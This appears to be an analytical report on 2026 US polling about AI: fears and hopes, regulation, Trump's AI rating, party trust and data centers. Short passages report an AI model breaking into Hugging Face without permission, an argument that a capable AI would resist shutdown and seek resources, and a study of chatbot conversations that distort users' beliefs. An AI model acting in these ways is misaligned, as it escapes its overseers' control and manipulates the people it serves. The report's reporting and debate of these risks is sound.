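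Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Talev that young people were "thumbs-down on everything", including the president, the economy and both parties, and that AI was an easy thing to blame. His own survey gives some reason to doubt this, since 71% were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Pessimism is also not limited to young people, as three-quarters of all adults in the October poll rated the economy negatively.

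Party accounts for very little of the age gap. In the Generation Lab survey, 37% of respondents were Democrats and 26% were Republicans, a more Democratic mix than the country's. If a group with that mix had answered like the Democrats, Republicans and independents in the October poll, about 57% would have called AI bad for society, compared with 56% for a group with the national mix from April. The actual figure for adults under 30 was 65%.

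Worries about thinking skills and the loss of trust in companies are the better explanations, because young adults differ from people a little older on both. But young adults aren't the most critical on every question. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 55% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, close to the 52% among all adults.

### Why people rate AI better for themselves than for society

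Survey respondents tend to rate their own situation better than the country's. They know their own lives firsthand but learn about the country mostly from the news, which focuses on what has gone wrong. Many also believe they cope better than other people.

People can be far more satisfied with their own lives than with the state of the country. Brookings (2026), a think tank in Washington, found in Gallup's 2026 data that 80% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal lives, but only 3% were satisfied with the way things were going in the United States. The 8-point gap between views of AI's effect on society and on people's own lives is small by comparison, and the general tendency to rate one's own life more favorably could easily explain all of it.

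Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found something similar when they asked about AI and thinking. They surveyed 1,505 adults for Elon University in May. Among those who used AI chatbots, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. Yet 55% of all adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. The comparison is loose, because one question was about users' experience so far and the other was about everyone's future. Among chatbot users, 51% also said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts with chatbots at least some of the time, and 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on them.

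The October poll offered no middle option, but that did not create the gap between answers about society and answers about people's own lives. "Bad" led "good" by 15 points on society and trailed by 1 point on the personal question, a difference of 16 points. Gottfried and colleagues offered both "equally positive and negative" and "not sure", and the difference was still 16 points, with negative answers leading by 24 points on society and 8 on people's own lives.

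People who are gloomy about the country might think worse of AI's effect on it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) described a Gallup study of 37 countries in which negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested that people who are already worried or stressed may carry that feeling over to AI, though he said the data could not show how much.

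The October results by party are a rough test of this idea. Satisfaction with the country had fallen especially sharply among Democrats during Trump's second term, according to the University of Maryland (2026), which used the same Gallup series as Brookings. If unhappiness with the country caused the gap on AI, the gap should be much wider among Democrats than among Republicans. It was 8 points for Democrats and 6 for Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unhappiness with the country therefore seems to explain little of the gap, although a tendency to think well of oneself, which is unrelated to politics, could still contribute to it.

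The other possibility is that people are describing what they see. Suppose AI saves 90 workers out of 100 an hour a day, and the other 10 lose their jobs to it. The 90 could truthfully call AI good for them even if all 100 reasonably called it bad for society. In the Generation Lab survey, eight times as many young people knew someone who they thought had lost a job to AI as believed they had lost one themselves, which shows how a harm that falls on a few people can be known to many more.

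One way to compare these explanations is to look at age. The table subtracts the percentage of positive answers from the percentage of negative ones, using the February figures from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Age | Use chatbots | Negative lead, society | Negative lead, personally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 66% | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| 30 to 49 | 61% | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 50 to 64 | 42% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
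| 65 and over | 23% | 20 | 11 | 9 |

The gap is about half as wide among people aged 65 and over as in the other groups. A general habit of rating one's own life above the country's should affect older people too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap among younger people. Job losses that fall on others don't explain the pattern well either, because most people over 65 are retired, which should make their gap the widest.

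The oldest group differs from the others in how few of them use chatbots. Few therefore get the personal benefits that can improve people's view of AI's effect on them without changing their view of its effect on the country. The gap between these two views doesn't track chatbot use exactly, since people aged 50 to 64 use chatbots much less than those aged 30 to 49 but have nearly as wide a gap. The oldest group was also the least certain, with 29% unsure how AI would affect them.

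The most likely explanation is a mix of real personal benefits and people's tendency to view their own lives more favorably. Neither applies to the 49% of adults who called AI bad for them personally.

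## Which harms Americans fear from AI and which benefits they expect

Ipsos also asked about five harms that the growth of AI might cause and four benefits it might bring. Majorities saw a "high risk" of four of the harms, but no more than about a third saw a "big chance" of any benefit. The figures for harms are from ABC News, and those for benefits are from the same article as republished by WOND Radio. A dash means the article gives no figure for that group.

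| Possible result of AI's growth | Answer | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | High risk | 73% | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| Many jobs disappear | High risk | 65% | Over half | Over half | Over half |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | High risk | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | High risk | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
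| Humans become extinct | High risk | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Everyday tasks become easier | Big chance | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| The US dominates AI technology | Big chance | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| People become more productive | Big chance | 20% | – | – | – |
| People become more productive | Little or no chance | 38% | – | – | – |
| AI creates many new jobs | Big chance | 13% | 9% | – | 17% |
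| AI creates many new jobs | Little or no chance | 52% | 60% | 54% | 42% |

### Differences by party, income and age

The parties differed most on inequality, which Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see as a high risk. The gap was 16 points on extinction and 13 on people losing the ability to decide for themselves. If the parties' shares of the sample were the same as in April, the margin of error on these gaps is about 5 points, or between 7 and 8 if only half the sample answered. All three gaps are too large to be chance, but the last two are too close to rank.

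Hacking and job losses seem to divide the parties much less, since majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk of each. But ABC gives no exact party figures for either, so the gaps could still be sizable. For example, if 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans saw a high risk of job losses, that would be consistent with the national figure of 65%.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI is not a polarized issue, although the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The October results fit that conclusion fairly well for hacking and jobs, but not for inequality.

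One reason may be that the parties already disagreed about inequality. A Republican who expects AI to make some people very rich may not see that as a harm, and so may not call it a high risk. The results by income support this reading. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of greater inequality, so political outlook seems to matter more than income.

The article gives exact figures by age for only one harm. Among adults under 50, 67% saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI. Since a little over half of adults are under 50, the figure for adults 50 and older must be about 56%. The under-50 group includes both students and people in their 40s, so its figure can't show whether the youngest adults were the most worried.

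Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats about every benefit for which ABC gives party figures, but no majority of them saw a big chance of any one benefit. The gap was widest, at 16 points, on US dominance in AI, which Trump has made a central reason for building data centers. On new jobs, 42% of Republicans saw little or no chance and 17% saw a big chance.

### What "high risk" and "big chance" can mean

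Some of the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction may not expect it, because "high risk" can refer to severity as well as likelihood. Engineers and insurers commonly measure risk as probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A flight with a 2% chance of crashing is high risk by any normal standard, although it will probably land safely.

The wording ABC reports also sets no time limit, which can greatly affect people's answers. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated from a 2023 survey that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years.

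Other pollsters have instead asked how concerned people are. YouGov found in 2023 that 18% of adult citizens were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while 10% thought it impossible. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction by the share of people at least somewhat concerned. YouGov had reworded an earlier version of the question to remove the assumption that AI could end humanity, and the results hardly changed.

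The table shows how much the answer depends on the question. Some of the differences may also reflect changes in opinion since 2023.

| Question about AI and extinction | Year | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| At least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 2023 | 9% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 2023 | 22% |
| High risk (ABC News) | 2026 | 33% |
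| Very or somewhat concerned (YouGov) | 2023 | 46% |
| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 2026 | About two-thirds |

A pollster can remove much of the ambiguity by asking about likelihood and impact separately. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, for a survey published in 2019, defined a "global risk" as an uncertain event that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's people. It then asked respondents how likely each risk was within 10 years and, in a separate question, how large its impact would be. Using two questions makes a questionnaire longer, and the October poll already covered many other subjects.

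The harms are hard to compare with the benefits because "high risk" can refer to how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, while "big chance" refers only to likelihood. Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of eliminating many jobs and a 40% chance of creating many could reasonably call the first a high risk and deny that the second has a big chance. This may explain part of the gap between the 65% who feared job losses and the 13% who expected new jobs. It can't explain all of it, because 52% said AI had little or no chance of creating many jobs.

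ABC noted that about as many people saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (34%) as saw a high risk of it causing human extinction (33%). The similar percentages don't mean that Americans consider the two outcomes equally likely.

About 42% of respondents must have either given an answer between "big chance" and "little or no chance" on productivity or skipped the question, and about 35% must have done the same on new jobs. For the harms, the article reports only the "high risk" answers, so some of the 67% who did not see a high risk of extinction may have seen a moderate one.

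### Hacking

More Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems than of any other harm. By October, OpenAI's models had already done this by breaking into Hugging Face.

It is less clear how often such attacks harm ordinary people. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares June and September 2026 polls by Ipsos and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident showed no detectable increase in the months after Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model.

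This is useful evidence because it measures what happened to people instead of what a model can do in a test. But a survey can miss a small increase, and people often learn only months later, if at all, that someone has stolen their data. Attacks on companies, hospitals or power grids may never show up in a survey of individuals. The second poll was also too early to capture anything later in the autumn.

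"AI hacking" could mean a model acting on its own, as at Hugging Face, or a criminal using a model as a tool. Better control of models by their developers would mainly help with the first danger. Protection against criminals also depends on how quickly companies fix weak software. The 73% figure doesn't show which danger people had in mind.

### Job losses and new jobs

The 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs are in line with other polls from 2026. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs in the United States, and 65% said decrease, 18% said increase and 17% expected no effect. The exact match is partly luck, since the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos question was about the risk of job losses and the CBS question was about whether the number of jobs would rise or fall.

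Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a June Reuters/Ipsos poll (Lange and Rozen, 2026). Voters were less negative about AI's effect on the economy as a whole than on job creation. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in April, 42% of registered voters said AI hurt the national economy and 27% said it helped. On job creation, "hurts" led by 35 points. Some voters apparently expect AI to help the economy grow without adding jobs.

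The best-known evidence of actual job losses comes from a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to generative AI had fallen by 16% relative to that of similar workers in less exposed jobs, according to The Greek Courier (2026). If employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 4%, for example, that would mean an actual decline of about 13%. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held up, which suggests that companies were hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing established staff.

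AI may not be responsible for the whole decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and beginners usually suffer first when hiring slows. The Stanford researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole company, but this can't rule out every other cause. The Greek Courier also reported that the US job market had shrunk in five of the nine months before March 2026, and that a record 25% of unemployed workers had four-year degrees in November 2025. The 25% figure is weak evidence about AI, because the share of all workers with degrees has been rising too.

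*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study by Anthropic's economists, found that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI were more likely to be female, older, well paid and highly educated. It found no clear rise in unemployment among them since late 2022, although there were signs that companies were hiring fewer young people. Anthropic sells AI, but its result is compatible with Stanford's, because a graduate who fails to get a first job in one field may take one in another, or go back to school, without counting as unemployed.

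The evidence supports concern about entry-level work in certain occupations. It does not yet show AI eliminating jobs on the scale that the October question suggests. But that question was about the future, and the data cover the effects of earlier, weaker models.

The public is more pessimistic about new jobs than history would suggest. Autor, Chin and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. But that change took almost 80 years, and the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. Unlike the tractor, AI might also be able to do many of the new jobs itself. Economists have no reliable way to tell in advance whether the public is right.

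A person can consistently expect AI to both eliminate and create many jobs, but a good part of the public expects only the losses. In the poll, 65% saw a high risk of large job losses and 52% saw little or no chance of many new jobs, so at least 17% of adults must hold both views. The true share is probably much higher, because people who fear job losses are also likely to doubt that new jobs will replace the lost ones.

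### Dependence on AI

Sixty-two percent of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, even though this is a more drastic outcome than relying on a chatbot for advice. They may have been thinking mostly of other people. In the Elon University survey by Rainie and Anderson, 39% of chatbot users felt they were becoming too dependent themselves.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives some support to the fear. In its experiment, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Those who used it to ask for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

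The quiz measured what people had just learned, not whether they could still make decisions. People can also sensibly choose not to learn what a tool does well, as most have with long division. The danger is greater when they have to catch the tool's mistakes, because that takes the same knowledge the programmers failed to acquire.

A second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), dealt more directly with decisions. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, or lead them to adopt values or take actions that were not really their own. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for this, but the rate was higher when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and it had risen over time. Users also tended to rate these conversations more favorably than others, so training models to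 please users might make the problem worse.

Severe cases are rare, at one in 1,000 conversations, but a service with a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day would still have 100,000 of them daily. The researchers could judge only the text of the conversations, not what people did afterward.

Some professionals worry about uses of AI that never cause a measurable mistake. Lauren Hayes, a clinical psychologist in Washington state, told Lange and Rozen that a few of her clients were consulting AI about their anxiety between therapy sessions. She doubted that AI could match a person's grasp of nuance. A chatbot at midnight may be better than nothing for some clients, but it may keep others from practicing how to cope alone, which therapy is meant to help them do.

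These studies show that AI can weaken learning and sometimes distort a person's judgment. Neither followed people for years, so neither could show that they were losing the general ability to decide for themselves. The public's fear of that loss goes well beyond the evidence, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Easier tasks and productivity

In the October poll, only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive. This is surprising, because in the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about 30% of all adults used chatbots and thought they helped their productivity.

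The difference may be a matter of degree, since saving a few minutes a day is not necessarily a "big" gain. People may also think that others will use the time they save to do less, which could explain why more adults expected everyday tasks to become easier (34%) than expected people to become more productive.

Companies have reported a similar pattern. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% said that it had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

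The effect on individual tasks can be larger. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. METR repeated the experiment with some of the same people and estimated in February 2026 that they were now 18% faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was.

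Models have improved considerably since both studies, so the gains are probably larger now. A company still has to check the output, retrain staff and reorganize its work before faster tasks lead to more or better products. The view of the 38% who saw little or no chance of people becoming more productive is hard to reconcile with the results for individual tasks, but executives' answers give it some support for the economy as a whole.

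### Extinction

AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and they have no experiment or historical record that could settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, are among the most prominent of those who worry. They argue that developers can't specify or check exactly what goals their models acquire in training. A system far more capable than people could pursue a goal that nobody intended. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off and to gain more resources, because both would help with almost any goal. Competition makes this worse by rewarding companies that release powerful systems before they understand them. Company executives used the same reasoning in their September warnings.

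Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the argument. He says the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He expects them to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. Critics reply that a system with no urge to dominate could still seek power as a means to another goal, and that gradual improvement works only if the early failures are survivable.

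Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue instead in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model's abilities turn into real power only as people and institutions adopt it, which takes decades and leaves many chances to keep control. How convincing this is depends partly on whether a model can gain power without being adopted. The break-in at Hugging Face was very far from extinction, but it suggests that models can sometimes affect the outside world without permission.

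Many researchers consider extinction from AI unlikely but possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most of the researchers contacted did not respond, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject.

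Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He plainly considers that risk high, even though his estimate means humanity will probably survive.

Many risk experts also worry about AI. According to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI became the top concern of the risk experts surveyed for the insurer AXA, ahead of climate change. The ranking covers every kind of danger from AI, so it doesn't show how many of the experts fear extinction.

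## What the poll found about regulation, Trump and the parties

About two-thirds of American adults in the October poll said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI's growth and development, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. About two-thirds also disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, while 30% approved.

The table uses the party figures in ABC's article, as WOND Radio republished it. The article gives no Trump rating for Republicans as a whole, so the figure in the table is a calculation, explained below. A dash means the article gives no figure.

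| Group | Government not doing enough to regulate AI | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 92% |
| Independents | 66% | 75% |
| All Republicans | 54% | About 32% |
| MAGA Republicans | – | 20% at most |
| Other Republicans | – | 50% |

### Support for more regulation

Demand for regulation was already this high before the warnings and the White House accord of September. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked nearly the same question in the summer, 68% answered "too little". The hacking and the executives' alarm evidently did not greatly increase support for regulation.

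Very few people wanted less regulation. In both Annenberg surveys, 8% said the government had done too much. In October, one in ten gave neither of the reported answers, and most of them probably also thought the government had done too much.

Support for regulation also extends to people who like AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The share varied little by age, with a low of 64% among people aged 30 to 49 and a high of 74% among those under 30.

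The October question was about the federal government, which more people want in charge of regulating AI than the states. When Annenberg asked in the spring which should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. A third were not sure, which suggests that many people want rules but haven't thought much about who should write them.

People who say the government isn't doing enough may want different things from it. One person may want safety tests for the most advanced models, another protection for children who use chatbots, and a third limits on data centers. Gottfried and colleagues found in February that most people also doubt the government would regulate AI well.

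### How Republicans can approve of Trump and want more regulation

About 6 in 10 Republicans were MAGA supporters, 80% of whom approved of Trump's handling of AI. Among other Republicans, 49% approved. Weighting the two groups by size gives the approval rate for all Republicans:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 49% = 67.6%

If the MAGA share were 55% or 65% instead of 60%, Republican approval would be 66% or 69%, still about two-thirds.

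Among Republicans, 54% also said the government was not doing enough. That share and the share who approved of Trump on AI add up to about 122%, so at least 22% of Republicans both approved of him on AI and wanted more regulation. That is about a third of those who approved. The overlap is probably larger, because it would be 22% only if every Republican who did not approve wanted more regulation.

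Some of the Republicans who wanted more regulation were almost certainly MAGA supporters. If 66% of non-MAGA Republicans wanted more, the same share as independents, then about 46% of MAGA Republicans must have wanted it too. Even if the non-MAGA share was 80%, as it was among Democrats, the MAGA share would be about 37%.

The two answers are consistent. One question was about Trump and the other about the federal government, which includes Congress. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so a Republican could approve of the president's work and still fault lawmakers. "Handling AI" also covers more than regulation. Someone who cares most about staying ahead of China might approve of Trump for that reason and still want stricter safety rules. Others may have seen the accord and the new task force as a good start, with much left to do.

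Loyalty to Trump probably matters more than any of these reasons. According to WWAY's *GOP stays competitive in midterms despite Trump's negative ratings* (2026), about 9 in 10 MAGA Republicans in the February poll by the same sponsors said party leaders should follow Trump's leadership, compared with roughly 4 in 10 other Republicans. In October, MAGA Republicans also rated him higher on AI than other Republicans did, though the gap was smaller. A person who generally trusts Trump can approve of his work on AI without knowing what he has done, and then answer the regulation question based on their views of regulation.

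### What happens when people can say "not sure"

Two other polls from around the same time found much lower disapproval of Trump's handling of AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported on September 14 that 57% of 1,000 respondents thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had done so well. The interviews apparently took place from August 21 to 26, the dates Katie Couric Media's *A New Poll Has Some Warning Signs for Trump* gives for the university's latest survey. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reported that 52% disapproved and 33% approved in a survey from October 1 to 5.

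In those polls, 20% and 15% of people gave neither a positive nor a negative rating. In the October poll hardly anyone did, because people had to choose one or the other or skip the question. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who gave no rating.

| Poll | Positive | Negative | No rating | Negative, among those who gave a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass, August | 23% | 57% | 20% | 71% |
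| Navigator, October 1–5 | 33% | 52% | 15% | 61% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9–13 | 30% | About two-thirds | 4% or less | 69% |

The missing option is enough to explain the difference from UMass. The UMass result would have matched October's if the 20% without a rating had been made to choose and had split about 60 to 40 against Trump. So there is no sign that Trump's September "hoax" posts hurt his rating or that the accord helped it. However, UMass asked how well he had handled AI, which is not quite the same as asking whether people approve or disapprove.

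It explains less of the difference from Navigator. Trump's approval in Navigator's poll was already 3 points above October's, so the results would match only if nearly all of the 15% disapproved, which is unlikely. The remaining difference probably comes from who answered, since the two polls were only about a week apart.

More people choose an option like "not sure" when they know less about the subject. In a July survey of voters for the news outlet Puck (2026), only 3% were unsure about Trump's handling of immigration, and 3% were unsure about foreign policy. When the April poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos asked people to rate six senior officials, 17% of all adults chose "no opinion" for Vice President JD Vance and 34% did for Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

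Perhaps one adult in six had no settled view of Trump's record on AI. The October figure of two-thirds includes their guesses and leanings. It fairly reflects which side people choose when they must pick one, but it overstates how many had firmly decided that his AI policy was bad. On the UMass scale, 43% gave the harshest answer, "not well at all".

### AI policy or Trump himself

Trump's 30% approval rating on AI was in line with his other ratings. ABC News reported that his overall approval in the October poll was a record low, which means it was no higher than the 36% he had reached three times in his first term. NPR's *Poll* (2026) describes a separate poll from October 13 to 19 that put his overall approval at 34%. In April, when his overall approval was 37%, his approval on eight subjects ranged from 23% on the cost of living to 45% on the situation at the Mexican border.

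The UMass results can be compared more closely because they come from one pollster. In August, 32% approved of Trump's overall performance and 64% disapproved, so 67% of those with an opinion disapproved. The equivalent figure for his handling of AI was 71%. The public's opinion of his handling of AI could therefore mostly reflect its opinion of him in general.

Democrats were 26 points more likely than Republicans to say the government was not doing enough about AI, and 16 points more likely to call AI bad for society. The gap on Trump's handling of AI was about 60 points, more than twice as large as either of those.

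Many people also rated Trump's handling of AI without having followed what he did. In the Navigator Research survey, 59% had heard little or nothing about his September moves on AI, yet 85% approved or disapproved of his handling of it. If both questions went to everyone, at least 44% rated him without having heard much about those moves. They may have known about earlier ones, such as his support for data centers.

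Trump's AI policy does seem to have hurt his standing somewhat, though. The share who thought he had handled AI poorly rose by 7 points between UMass Amherst's March and August polls, and the share answering "not well at all" rose from 36% to 43%. His overall disapproval rose only from 62% to 64% over the same months. If the March poll also had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on each change is at least 4 points. The rise on AI is therefore probably real, while the overall rise could be chance.

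Data centers are one possible cause. Opposition to them grew by 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, and Trump was their most prominent supporter. Demand for regulation hardly changed in those surveys, so it is a less likely cause. But none of these polls asked people why they rated Trump as they did. Some of his new critics may also have had no opinion in March and relied on their general view of him.

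Republican opinion is the other sign that policy mattered. In February, 85% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but in October only about 68% approved of his handling of AI. AI can't explain the whole gap, because he had lost some support in general by then. Still, Republican disapproval is more informative than Democratic disapproval because most Republicans like Trump, while the 92% of Democrats who disapproved would probably have said the same about almost any subject.

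Judging by the published figures, people's overall opinion of Trump explains most of the level of his AI rating, while AI policy explains a few points of it and probably much of its decline between March and August. For a firmer answer, analysts would need the individual responses, so they could compare people with the same overall opinion of Trump and see whether those who wanted more regulation rated him lower on AI.

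### Trust in the parties

About two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump on AI, but only 26% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 19% trusted the Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. At least four in ten adults must therefore have disapproved of Trump on AI without preferring the Democrats.

A larger share of people trusted neither party on this subject than on any other. The table ranks all 13 subjects by that share, using the topline from Ipsos. The last two columns show the change since the April poll, in percentage points. Two subjects were new in October.

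| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Change, Democrats | Change, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 26% | 19% | 49% | +7 | +1 |
| Reducing corruption in government | 32% | 23% | 41% | +6 | −3 |
| Israel and Gaza | 32% | 25% | 35% | – | – |
| Cost of living | 38% | 24% | 34% | +5 | −4 |
| Inflation | 37% | 23% | 33% | +6 | −7 |
| Taxes | 36% | 29% | 32% | +5 | −5 |
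| Iran | 37% | 26% | 30% | +3 | −6 |
| Healthcare | 44% | 21% | 30% | +2 | −4 |
| The economy | 37% | 28% | 29% | +4 | −6 |
| Transgender issues | 38% | 29% | 27% | – | – |
| Crime | 30% | 35% | 25% | +5 | −4 |
| Immigration | 37% | 35% | 24% | +3 | −4 |
| Education and schools | 41% | 27% | 24% | +3 | −3 |

On the other 12 subjects, an average of 30% said "neither". Corruption came closest to AI, but the 8-point gap between them is about twice the margin of error for that difference.

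Many of each party's own supporters did not trust it more than the other party on AI. Only 19% of all adults trusted the Republican Party more. If the sample had the same political makeup as in April, about 45% of adults were Republicans or independents who lean Republican, so at most 42% of that group can have trusted their own party more. The equivalent maximum for Democrats and independents who lean Democratic is 55%.

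Other polls also found that many Americans favored neither party on AI. In July, 51% of people told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. In Navigator's survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or didn't know, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Democrats led "Trump and Republicans", which Navigator offered as a single option, by 32% to 23%. Among people who chose a side, 58% chose the Democrats in both Navigator's survey and the October poll.

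Some people who answered "neither" distrust both parties, which is presumably why corruption ranks second. Others may not know where the parties stand on AI. The parties have argued about taxes and healthcare for decades, but their positions on AI were still new and each party was internally divided. Ipsos didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, so people who were unsure could only skip the question, and just 1% of respondents did. Offering "neither" and "don't know" separately would show how many people were in each group. A party could win over people who don't know its position by explaining it, but those who distrust both parties would be harder to persuade.

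In April, about as many Americans trusted the Democrats on AI (19%) as trusted the Republicans (18%), and 51% trusted neither. In October, the Democrats' lead in the poll was 6 points larger. The margin of error for that change is about 5 points, so their lead probably grew, but perhaps by very little.

Little of this gain seems to be due to AI itself. The Democrats' position improved on all 11 subjects that Ipsos asked about in both polls. Their margin against Republicans improved by an average of about 9 points on the other ten subjects, more than it did on AI. NPR also reported in October that voters' trust in Republicans on their most important issues was at a record low.

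The Democrats rose 7 points on AI, their largest gain on any subject, but the Republicans lost nothing. On each of the other ten subjects, the Republicans lost between 3 and 7 points. They may have avoided a loss on AI because their 18% in April was already their lowest figure on any subject and consisted mostly of firm supporters.

Over the same period, the share who trusted both parties equally on AI fell from 11% to 6%, well beyond the margin of error. In April, that share was higher for AI than for any other subject, and it changed by no more than 2 points on the others. The most likely explanation is that some people who had seen no difference between the parties on AI began to see one, and that most of them moved toward the Democrats. Ipsos drew a new sample for each poll, so the figures can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

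## What the poll found about new data centers

In the October poll, 66% of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States and 30% supported it. A larger share, 72%, opposed a new data center in their own community. ABC News did not report how many would support a local one, but it can't have been more than 28%. The table shows responses to the local question by group, taken from WOND Radio's republished copy of ABC's article.

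| Group | Oppose a new data center in their community |
|---|---|
| All adults | 72% |
| Democrats | 81% |
| Independents | 76% |
| Republicans | 58% |
| Aged under 30 | 80% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% |
| Rural residents | 78% |
| Suburban residents | 72% |
| Urban residents | 69% |

### Differences between groups

Republicans were the least opposed to a data center in their community, but a clear majority still did not want one, even though they were almost evenly split on AI itself. Democrats and Republicans differed by 23 points on local data centers, compared with 16 points on whether AI is bad for society.

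The age gap is mostly between adults under 30 and everyone else. If people under 30 were 20% of the weighted sample, as in April, and those 65 and over were a little more than a fifth, about 70% of adults aged 30 to 64 must have been opposed, nearly the same share as in the oldest group.

Opposition was 9 points higher among rural residents than urban ones. If about one respondent in five lived in a rural area, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 5 points, or 7 if Ipsos asked only half the sample. The gap is probably real. The 6-point gap between rural and suburban residents is less certain.

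According to ABC's article, city residents are much less likely to face data center construction nearby. Yet 69% of them were opposed, so most urban opposition can't be mainly about the prospect of living beside a building site.

On the national question, the article gives a figure for only one group, MAGA Republicans, whose support was the highest at 53%. The sample included around 460 of them, so the margin of error is close to 5 points and their true support may not be a majority. If they made up 18% of adults, as the April party figures suggest, they accounted for almost a third of national support for new data centers, and support among everyone else was about 25%.

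### What the small gap between the two questions implies

In the poll, 72% opposed a local data center and 66% opposed building them nationally. The small gap suggests that most local opponents objected to data centers in general, rather than accepting them only elsewhere (the "not in my backyard" attitude).

This argument depends on a difference of 6 points, which is small but larger than the margin of error whether or not the same people answered both questions. Ipsos (2026) put several of the poll's questions to only half the sample, possibly including these two. If each question went to a different half, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points. If the same people answered both, the margin is only 1 or 2 points, because most of them would have given the same answer twice.

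At least 6% of adults must oppose a local data center without opposing new ones nationally. The share could be higher, since some people may oppose new ones nationally but not locally, perhaps because their own town needs the tax revenue. If 5% of adults held that view, 11% would oppose only a local data center and 61% would oppose both, which would still be 85% of all local opponents. The explanation that people just don't want data centers near them would have fit public opinion better in March 2025, when Change Research found that 65% of voters supported building them elsewhere in the country.

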